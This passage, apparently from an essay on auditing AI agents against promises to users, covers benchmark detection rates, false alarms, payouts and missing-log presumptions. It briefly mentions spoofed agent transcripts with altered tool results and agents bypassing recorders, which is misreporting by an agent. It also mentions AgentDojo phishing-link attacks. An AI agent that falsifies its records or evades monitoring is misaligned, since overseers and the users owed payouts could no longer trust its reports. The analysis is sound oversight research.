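| ClawsBench | 8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 5 of 51 |
| All (AgentDojo unchanged) | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 |

AgentDojo accounts for much of the overall result, and its promises matched the attacks unusually closely. One prohibited messages containing the exact phishing link used in an attack, which a real provider couldn't know beforehand. Without AgentDojo, the system detected 18% of violations with ordinary logging and 59% with better logging. This improvement suggests that many violations go undetected because consent is given in conversation, where a simple program can't find it. The correct answers for τ³-bench and ClawsBench are also somewhat uncertain, because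 they come from a majority vote of three language models. Human reviewers agreed with the vote on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

False alarms would cost the provider money. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the address wasn't on the promise's list of permitted recipients. At the overall false-alarm rate of 7.4%, a provider with 10,000 faultless sessions could face about 740 undeserved payouts if every eligible user filed a claim. The deposit in the paper's example covers ten payouts. Running the system costs less than a cent per session and adds less than 80 milliseconds per tool call.

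The same-records proof still applies to this design. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recorder correctly and that the agent can't bypass it or falsify what it records. If the harness never records a refund, the log will still match every checkpoint and the shop will lose its claim. The assumption about agents is also optimistic, because they mention that the spoofed transcripts in the OpenAI case contained altered tool results.

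### Should a missing record count as a violation?

The best argument for presuming a violation when a log is missing is about incentives. If an operator pays less for a missing log than for a log that proves a violation, an operator that knows it broke the rule can save money by destroying the log. Hua and colleagues set the two payments equal. The operator also chooses the storage and backups, so it can prevent the loss far more easily than a customer can.

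An honest operator could probably afford this presumption. If customers dispute 1,000 refunds a year, each worth 450 dollars, and the shop has lost the log for one in 200, the presumption costs it 2,250 dollars a year.

Zhao argues against a presumption with tx-31, the email whose grant log the firm lost. The record lacks the approval, but someone may well have approved the email properly, so reporting a violation would be an error. A presumption also gives dishonest claimants a reason to attack the recorder, since a customer who could crash it at the right moment would win automatically. And if operators are penalized only for losing entries, some will choose to record less.

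Both sides can be right if the auditor's finding and the payment are separate. For tx-31, the auditor can report that nobody knows whether the email complied and that the firm failed to keep a record. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log this way, apart from the verdict. A contract can then make the operator pay for the lost record without anyone declaring a violation. A conventional insurer could cover honest losses of this kind, but it would need to charge more for badly kept logs, or its customers would have less reason to keep good ones.

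The presumption should apply only to the organisation that controlled the log. If the shop loses its records, the loss is not evidence that Ortiz approved a refund carelessly, and the shop shouldn't be able to discipline Ortiz because of it. The presumption should also require some outside sign that an action took place, or anyone could demand payment over a refund that never existed. The payment company's list provides that sign for refunds. An agent that only reads confidential files may leave no trace outside the operator's systems, and the person whose file it read might never know they had a claim.
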